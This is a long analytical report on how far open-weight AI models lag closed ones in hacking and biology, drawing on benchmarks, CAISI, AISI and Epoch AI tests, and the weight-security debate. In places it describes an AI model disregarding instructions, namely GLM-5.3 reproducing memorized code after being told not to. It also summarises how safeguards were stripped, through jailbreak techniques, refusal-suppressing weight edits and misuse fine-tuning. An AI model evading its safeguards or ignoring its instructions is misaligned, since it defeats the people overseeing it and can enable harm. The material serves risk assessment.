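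For the price of one range run with Opus, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds by luck, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time. Someone running stolen weights pays for computing rather than the developer's price, so the comparison is a poor guide to a thief's costs.

### Is the lag longer than in general ability?

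American estimates disagree on whether the gap is wider for hacking. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reported that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74% on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag hacking tasks.

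By July 2026 CAISI had found the opposite for a newer model. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. CAISI placed models on a scale like the one used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time.

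The individual scores help to explain the rating. CAISI reported the following percentages, with a margin of error of a few points on most of them:

| Test | What it covers | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Building exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | Capture-the-flag | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
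| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 was far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and hasn't published, but much closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of similar skills. CAISI also noted that GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6 on its own software test, although Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public, so if open-weight developers tune their models to public tests, as the results on private benchmarks suggest, CAISI's hacking rating could be a little generous to GLM-5.2. Tuning can't fully explain the rating, because AISI found the same four-month lag on its own narrow tasks.

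Epoch AI finds that open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general ability. Its Cyber-ECI combines about 15 hacking benchmarks with the same method that its general index applies to broader ones. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the Cyber-ECI, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The general lag averaged four months from January to May.

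These two figures are not quite comparable. The four-month average rises to six months without Epoch AI's allowance for noise, so if the cyber figure makes no such allowance, most of the difference disappears. The cyber index also includes AISI's ranges and other tests of long attacks, where open-weight models do worst. CAISI's hacking tests were all shorter.

CAISI and Epoch AI also disagree about GLM-5.3. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI estimated a lag of about four months, compared with Epoch AI's six to seven. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring the lag at different dates. Six to seven months before Epoch AI's October analysis is mid-March to mid-April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of that time, it was less than five months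 behind when its weights came out at the end of August, which is close to CAISI's estimate.

Counting back from the end of August instead leads to February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. GLM-5.3 would then be no better than AISI found GLM-5.2 to be on narrow tasks. But other testers measured a large improvement between the two models, so the October starting point seems more likely.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Test | Estimated lag |
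|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 32-step range | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 32-step range | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All benchmarks | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | Hacking assessment | About 4 months |
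| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber-ECI | 6 to 7 months |

On this evidence, the lag in hacking ability is about as long as the general lag. It may be a month or two longer, but estimates from different methods differ by at least that much.

The lag was only about four months, but the difference in ability was large. In June, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February, but by then two much stronger ones existed, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI calculated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in closed models' hacking ability since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview nearly three times as high. The difference was so large because most of the closed models' progress over those four months came in the last two. AISI warned that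 its results didn't show whether open-weight models would repeat that jump.

### Long attacks

The length of a task seems to affect how far open-weight models lag more than its difficulty does. Both models that AISI tested had a longer lag on the 32-step attack than on short tasks. Some results suggest that the lag also grows with difficulty, but on AISI's narrow tasks GLM-5.2 kept level with the February models even at the expert level, though that level has only eight tasks.

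Another study rated tasks by how long they take professionals. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, it found that the best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts 3.2 hours, and that Z.ai's GLM-5, an earlier model, was 5.7 months behind. That lag falls between AISI's results for short tasks and for the long attack.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step range, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest closed model finished in six or seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if given initial access and told to.

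Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and with so few attempts its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The average number of steps completed is more reliable, but it makes the models look more alike than the completion rates do, because small differences at each step compound over a long attack. A model that succeeded at each of 32 steps 98.7% of the time would finish the attack about 66% of the time, while one that succeeded at each step 93% of the time would finish about 10% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and aren't independent, but this example shows how a model that is only slightly less reliable at each step can be far less likely to complete an attack. The weaker model would be at less of a disadvantage if the attacker could help it through the steps where it stalls.

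Later tests by the security company Irregular found the same weakness in GLM-5.3. Its CyScenarioBench tests whether models can carry out attacks with many dependent stages, based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It refused none of the scenarios. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reported that leading closed models had completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 scenarios, though in separate tests. The model that completed nine of ten was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

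Irregular's test also allows a rough comparison with older closed models. Epoch AI collected the share of runs each model completed, which was 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If Irregular gave GLM-5.3 the same number of attempts at each scenario, GLM-5.3 completed at most 3/13 of its runs, or 23%. That would put it below Mythos Preview, and perhaps near Opus 4.8, assuming the scenarios were equally hard.

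### Finding flaws and building exploits

The gap is narrower for finding flaws than for building exploits, partly because tests of finding flaws are poor. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored below both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Z.ai used the public versions of the American models, their filters may have blocked some of the work and lowered their scores.

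CyberGym is also nearly saturated. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of its vulnerabilities have descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, and it suspects that the highest achievable score is below 95%. Because the model is given a description of each flaw, CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw more than whether it can discover a new one. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark that measured discovery and still left room for improvement.

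Evidence from real software suggests that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was modest. After Anthropic gave it to companies to check their own code, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use, so the rise could come from far more searching rather than a better model. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had chosen to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in millions of lines, so this doesn't show that small models could replace Mythos Preview.

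Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than those tools had. Mozilla was more impressed, rating it as good as elite security researchers. Epoch AI concluded that it was very good at finding flaws, as earlier models had been, and that it stood out mainly for raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

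Memorized code can also inflate these results. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, code it had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had told it not to. Help Net Security reports that Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, which makes discovery scores less trustworthy for both kinds of model.

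Before August, the gap in building exploits was much clearer. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in the joint test, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. The leading American models reached the top level, arbitrary code execution, on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 reached it on none. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, few of which would be about advanced hacking.

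GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report, three points lower than in the joint test. Differences of a few points between testers are therefore uninformative, but the gap between 32% and 76% is far larger.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long and wanted to give defenders a head start. Participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff.

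GLM-5.2 did not end closed models' lead in hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the model rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on long tasks at roughly half the running cost, but a few weeks later CAISI measured its hacking ability as lower than either model's.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of which it rated critical or high. It also acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

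Z.ai's delay had a different purpose from Anthropic's restrictions. As *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, while Z.ai's limits lasted two weeks. Testing in that time could find problems with the model's refusals, but software makers had little time to fix flaws before attackers had the same tool.

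*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of the model, states that GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same base model, so all the gains came from training after pretraining. Z.ai reported that hacking ability grew faster than expected as it scaled up this training, and that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of building exploits. Z.ai also trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. An open-weight developer can therefore make large gains in hacking ability within about two months without training a new base model.

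Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The 410 attempts work out at ten for each of the 41 vulnerabilities. Two equally good models making 410 attempts each would often differ by six or more by chance, so this result doesn't show which model is better.

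Anthropic also used an internal benchmark in which a model has to take control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The difference between four and six successes is again too small to rank GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

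These results show that nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an open-weight model had roughly matched it at building complete exploits. They don't show that the open-weight model had caught up with closed models, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and described it as modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking. The leading American models in the July test also achieved full control on about half of the ExploitBench vulnerabilities, but that figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, which counts attempts rather than vulnerabilities.

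GLM-5.3 may also have matched Mythos Preview only at ExploitBench's top level. If it more than doubled GLM-5.2's score in CAISI's set-up, it would be above GPT-5.5's 40.7% on ExploitBench as a whole, but it might not be near Mythos Preview's 57.2%. Results on the Irregular scenarios also suggest it was weaker than Mythos Preview at long attacks.

Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells closed models and has called for limits on AI development. But its finding that a competitor's free model nearly equals its own restricted one is poor advertising, and CAISI separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Because Anthropic and an independent tester agree on the ranking among open-weight models, that ranking is more reliable than the claim that GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview.

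Fasano and colleagues also tested how easily attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Editing the weights to suppress refusals cut the refusal rate to 6%, according to Tom's Hardware, and the edited model kept most of its abilities. Tom's Hardware found this unsurprising, because people often publish such edited models, and noted that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power.

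Holding back strong models had some value if defenders used the months before GLM-5.3 well, and the vulnerabilities that Glasswing participants found suggest that they did. How much protection this gave depends on how many of those flaws the software's makers had fixed, and how many users had installed the fixes, by the end of August. Some commentators concluded that holding back strong models had become pointless. A Lawfare commentary called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk.

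### What GLM-5.3 could do to a real browser

In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on current versions of the Firefox browser to study the patch gap, the time between a software maker publishing the code that fixes a flaw and users receiving the update. During that time, anyone can read the fix and work out what it repairs. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version came out (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

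GLM-5.3 built a working exploit for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. When someone using one of those versions visited a web page the model had prepared, the page could read a file from their computer without any further action from them. The computing cost about $1,000 per version. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The model never refused, and no provider's safeguards blocked the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

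The $1,000 excludes a lot of preparation. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including experiments and building a realistic offline test environment. An attacker would have to repeat some of that effort, but could then reuse the results against each new version. The exploits for the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder.

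Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They said early results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were then due out in early November, might be better at this kind of work.

The experiment shows how much hacking ability a person could get without stealing a model, but not how far GLM-5.3 was behind closed models, because it didn't test any. Ament and colleagues write that attacks on the patch gap had previously needed a lot of time and expertise, or special access to closed models with advanced hacking skills. After August, someone with the money could attack Firefox this way using a model they had downloaded. A stolen closed model would have a real advantage over GLM-5.3 if it could do the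 same to Chrome.

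## Is the gap wider for biology and chemistry?

The few published tests that compare open-weight and closed models in biology suggest that open-weight models lag by between a few months and about eight months, which would be no wider than the gap in other fields. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on hacking. AISI and CAISI have measured how well open-weight models hack, but their published assessments of the same models don't rate their skill at dangerous biology. Chemistry is usually tested only as part of a wider science or weapons test, so there is almost no separate evidence on it.

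The main concern is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers can't measure this directly, so they use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems, harmless tasks that need similar skills, and occasionally trials with people in a real laboratory. They are trying to estimate uplift, which is how much more successful a person is with a model than without it.

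### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

One of the most detailed public tests dates from 2025, as OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, biology data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

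The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero and preserved its general ability. They then trained it on biology questions and expert data while it used a web browser. They compared the resulting model with three open-weight models and a version of o3 that didn't refuse. OpenAI had released o3, a closed model, that April.

The fine-tuned model came close to o3 but usually scored below it. The two were almost level on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists learn at the bench and rarely publish. Zhang's master's thesis, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), puts gpt-oss 1.2 percentage points below o3 on this test. Wallace and colleagues write that their version scored one point above o3, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*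 (2025) ranks o3 first. OpenAI used slightly different versions of gpt-oss for those last two documents, which could explain the disagreement. A one-point difference matters little, because some of the tests have confidence intervals several points wide.

On OpenAI's other biology tests, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3. All the models struggled to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. On a test of published procedures, every model scored below the median scientist's 42%.

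SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from new technology, ran four more tests. The fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model SecureBio tested. By the time SecureBio finished, two newer Chinese models had come out, and OpenAI found them competitive with its fine-tuned model.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rival open-weight models by not fine-tuning them for misuse. Using o3 as the closed model for comparison makes the gap look smaller than it was. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model might give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. It had rated o3 below that level. The study therefore shows that an open-weight model, after expensive tuning, could nearly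 match a closed model about four months old. It doesn't show how far the open-weight model was behind the best closed model of August 2025, and much stronger models of both kinds have come out since.

### Tests of newer open-weight models

The most direct comparison for 2026 comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which involve skills useful for both legitimate research and harm. The story gives no biology scores, so it doesn't show whether the model was further behind in biology than in hacking.

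CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI states that this benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a detailed wrong answer would score the same as a right one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on hacking.

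SecureBio has published scores for two slightly older open-weight models in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on three practical tasks that combine biology with programming. The first task was to design DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence. The second concerned the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and the third was to write a program for a laboratory robot. Each model attempted each task ten times and could earn partial credit. The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the models.

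| Model | Weights | DNA design | Order screening | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 94 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 100 | Refused | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 91 | Refused | 73 |
| Qwen3.5 | Open | 76 | 57 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 75 | 44 | 73 |
| Human experts | | 33 | 22 | 20 |

The open-weight models beat the human experts on every task, but they were 15 to 25 points behind the closed models on DNA design. On the robot task, Kimi K2.5 was level with GPT-5.4, though both scores have a standard error of more than ten points. The human scores are probably too low, because the 9 to 13 biologists on each task had to write code for work they would normally do with specialised software.

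These scores suggest a lag of roughly eight months. Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026, was about level overall with Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Sonnet 4 scored 96, 39 and 51. Kimi K2.5 did much worse on DNA design, slightly better on screening, and better on the robot by a margin that could be chance. Closed models led by about as much on private tests of general ability, but three tasks are too few to show whether biology differs.

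The scores omit the number that matters most to a thief, which is how well a closed model performs without its refusals, since a thief could remove them. Liu and colleagues excluded refused attempts, so GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 have no result on the screening task, and Opus 4.6's perfect score on DNA design covers fewer than half of its attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro did attempt the screening task and scored 21 points above the better open-weight model.

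Open-weight models also seem less reliable at ordinary biological data analysis. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) found that the strongest ones often produced a workable analysis, but that their results varied more and they failed to deliver the final output more often than closed models did. This resembles the hacking results, in which open-weight models fell further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

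### Why question scores can hide a gap

Most biology tests consist of written questions, and many are now too easy for the best models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models reached its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. Intelligibberish's blog post *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026) reports that Epoch AI researchers found two of the three main biology-risk benchmarks effectively saturated. None of the three measured whether a model could help someone make something in a laboratory.

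Saturated tests can hide a gap in biology and chemistry, as they can in general ability. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond but scored 19 points lower on the unpublished programming test. If CAISI had tested only science questions, GLM-5.2 would have seemed to match the best closed models.

A test can also lose its value before models reach full marks. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, and expert virologists average about 22%. SecureBio reported that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken it. Models could still score much higher, but no human result shows what another ten points would mean in a laboratory.

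The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that training on test questions can inflate biology scores too. This could easily happen, since Wallace and colleagues, in OpenAI's misuse study, trained their malicious version of the model on one widely used weapons-knowledge benchmark and part of another. An attacker who did the same would get a model that scored well on those benchmarks, whether or not it gave better help.

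The scores may also be similar because closed models improved slowly in biology. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 had effectively the same biological-risk capabilities as Opus 4.6. If closed models barely improved, an open-weight model a few months behind would be almost as capable. In hacking, closed models improved so much in April 2026 that a similar lag left a large difference in ability. But Anthropic's judgement probably depends partly on tests that have the same problems, so it is weak evidence that progress in biology slowed.

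### The laboratory trial

Putting people in a laboratory is a better way to measure practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this kind. The researchers assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or only the internet on tasks that together modelled part of the process of working with viruses. Earlier studies of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer.

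Four of the novices with language models (about 5%) completed the whole set of tasks, compared with five of those without (about 7%). The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices finish, but with so few finishers it could easily have missed a real effect. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

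The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, even though the models beat experts on written questions. It can't show what newer models would do, or what models do for people who already have laboratory training. It also doesn't measure the gap between closed and open-weight models, because it compared models with the internet.

Still, it suggests a limit on what a thief could have gained in 2025. Someone with an open-weight model can also use the internet, so they should do at least as well as someone with the internet alone, unless the model misleads them. A stolen model's advantage over an open-weight one should then be no larger than its advantage over the internet alone. If that advantage was small for novices in mid-2025, stealing a model of that generation would have helped them little.

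Laboratory automation could weaken this conclusion by making manual skill less important. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a laboratory robot, while a person passed the model photographs and error messages. The robot assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts. This was a standard procedure with a commercial kit, far from a full project, but the robot did some of the handwork that novices find hard.

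### Removing dangerous material from training data

Open-weight developers could also widen the gap in biology deliberately, by filtering dangerous biology out of the training text. The resulting model could be four months behind closed models in programming but years behind in its knowledge of pathogens. A stolen closed model trained without such filtering would then give a thief a larger advantage in biology than the general lag suggests.

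*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main experiment on how well filtering training data works. According to *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, a forum post that summarises it, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered text. The models did little better than random guessing on questions about biological risks but kept their general abilities. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing used for training.

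The protection also survived some tampering. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of text about biological risks, and the models still did far worse than the unfiltered ones.

However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. The researchers combined filtering with other defences, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents. Filtering removes memorized knowledge but leaves the model able to understand what it reads. For a thief, the extra value of unfiltered weights would therefore lie mostly in knowledge that is hard to find or piece together from documents.

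The results for gpt-oss look less promising. OpenAI used the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the halving, and the two did about equally well on biology. This mostly shows that halving the data had little effect, which is unsurprising if a model can learn a fact from half as many documents. It doesn't show what the filters achieved, because the researchers didn't compare gpt-oss with a version trained without them.

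OpenAI is the clearest case of a major open-weight developer that filters its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites gpt-oss as an example of developers adopting protections against tampering, but lists their real-world effectiveness as a key evidence gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still treats shared filters for training data as a research priority.

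The evidence on whether the leading Chinese models were trained on filtered data is indirect. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 beat experts on SecureBio's practical tasks and rarely refused. This doesn't rule out filtering, because two of the three tasks rely on standard molecular biology that a careful filter would leave in.

Closed models may be filtered too. OpenAI first used its filters on GPT-4o, so a thief who stole one of its later models might find some of the same knowledge missing. But a closed developer has less reason to filter heavily, since it can block dangerous requests on its own servers and may want its models to keep biology knowledge for customers who do medical research.

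## What did DeepSeek-R1 change in the debate over guarding weights?

DeepSeek-R1 made it harder to argue that American laboratories were years ahead of China and would stay that far ahead if they kept their secrets. It weakened the case for guarding weights less, partly because that case mostly concerned models that nobody had built yet. Since R1 came out in January 2025, open-weight models have stayed months behind closed ones, and laboratories seem to have tightened their security.

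### The case for strict security in 2024

The best-known case for guarding weights came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who published a book-length series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that a finished model is only a large file, so a rival who copies it gets the result of all the money and research behind it. He had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, describes as AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people. Aschenbrenner thought laboratories might build it by 2027, but Kannegieter doubted the assumptions behind that date.

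Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. A country far behind could use it to automate its own research and build much more capable systems. In that case, he wrote, "any lead the US had would vanish". He thought a lead of one or two years would leave time to make AI systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a race with no time for caution.

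He cared little about the weights that existed in 2024, because he thought stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would not help China much. He wanted work on weight security to start at once only because the new hardware and data-centre designs would take years to develop. He thought algorithmic secrets were more urgent, because he expected the techniques that laboratories were then working on, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), to matter more than a tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing power. If the laboratories kept those secrets, he expected them to be years ahead of China and closed models to pull further ahead of open ones.

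Aschenbrenner answered the objection that security slows research by arguing that America would do better to work at 90% of its pace and keep its lead than to work at full pace and have everything stolen. He acknowledged that a laboratory acting alone might lose customers to less careful competitors, so he wanted all the laboratories to accept the slowdown together.

Some writers on AI safety forums treated leaks as the problem underlying all the others, because a thief has no reason to keep the developer's safeguards. Others replied that a thief would always be somewhat behind the laboratory that trained the model. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, an undated forum post, argued that better security could make countries race harder, because winning is worth less if a rival can easily steal the winner's weights. The post presented this as a plausible side effect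 and did not claim that it outweighed the benefits of security.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. The MIT licence on R1's weights lets anyone use, change and sell the model. DeepSeek (2025) also allowed people to train other models on R1's answers. It published six smaller models it had made this way, and claimed that the two largest matched OpenAI's o1-mini.

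DeepSeek published the method too. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company gave its pretrained model, V3-Base, problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded it for correct answers, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's success rate on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% as it learned to reason at greater length and check its own steps. The output of the resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the researchers first trained V3-Base on thousands of readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning.

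Guo and colleagues estimate that the computing for this work cost $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour. This is in addition to the $5.6 million for V3's final training run, and neither figure includes salaries or the purchase of the chips. The table compares R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, using results reported by DeepSeek.

| Test | What it covers | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
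|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |

DeepSeek described R1 as "on par" with o1, which is fair for mathematics and for this software test. *AISN 47 Reasoning Models*, an AI safety newsletter, reported that R1 scored 9.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and that this was the highest score of any public model at the time. But the blog post *On DeepSeek's r1* judged its answers slightly worse than o1's and further behind o1 Pro's. R1 scored below even o1-preview on the private WeirdML tests, which supports that judgement. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and that they had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking the results took too long.

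R1 weakened Aschenbrenner's hopes for secrecy more than his argument about weights. Reinforcement learning was among the techniques he most wanted to protect, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a working recipe four months after OpenAI showed its first results. DeepSeek may have worked the method out alone, heard about it, or learned from the answers of OpenAI's models, but in any case OpenAI's secrecy protected the method for only a few months. R1 doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, because he had also predicted that laboratories would leak their main breakthroughs within one or two years, and he could attribute China's progress to such leaks.

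### Is a lead of a few months worth protecting?

One response to R1 was that secrecy gains too little time to justify its drawbacks. The policy researcher Miles Brundage answered this view in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, published soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, without naming anyone who held it. He summarized the challenge as the question of why anyone should guard weights if DeepSeek could replicate o1 for a few million dollars. He used "security doomers" for people who believe either that laboratories cannot keep out the most capable states or that trying would slow research too much.

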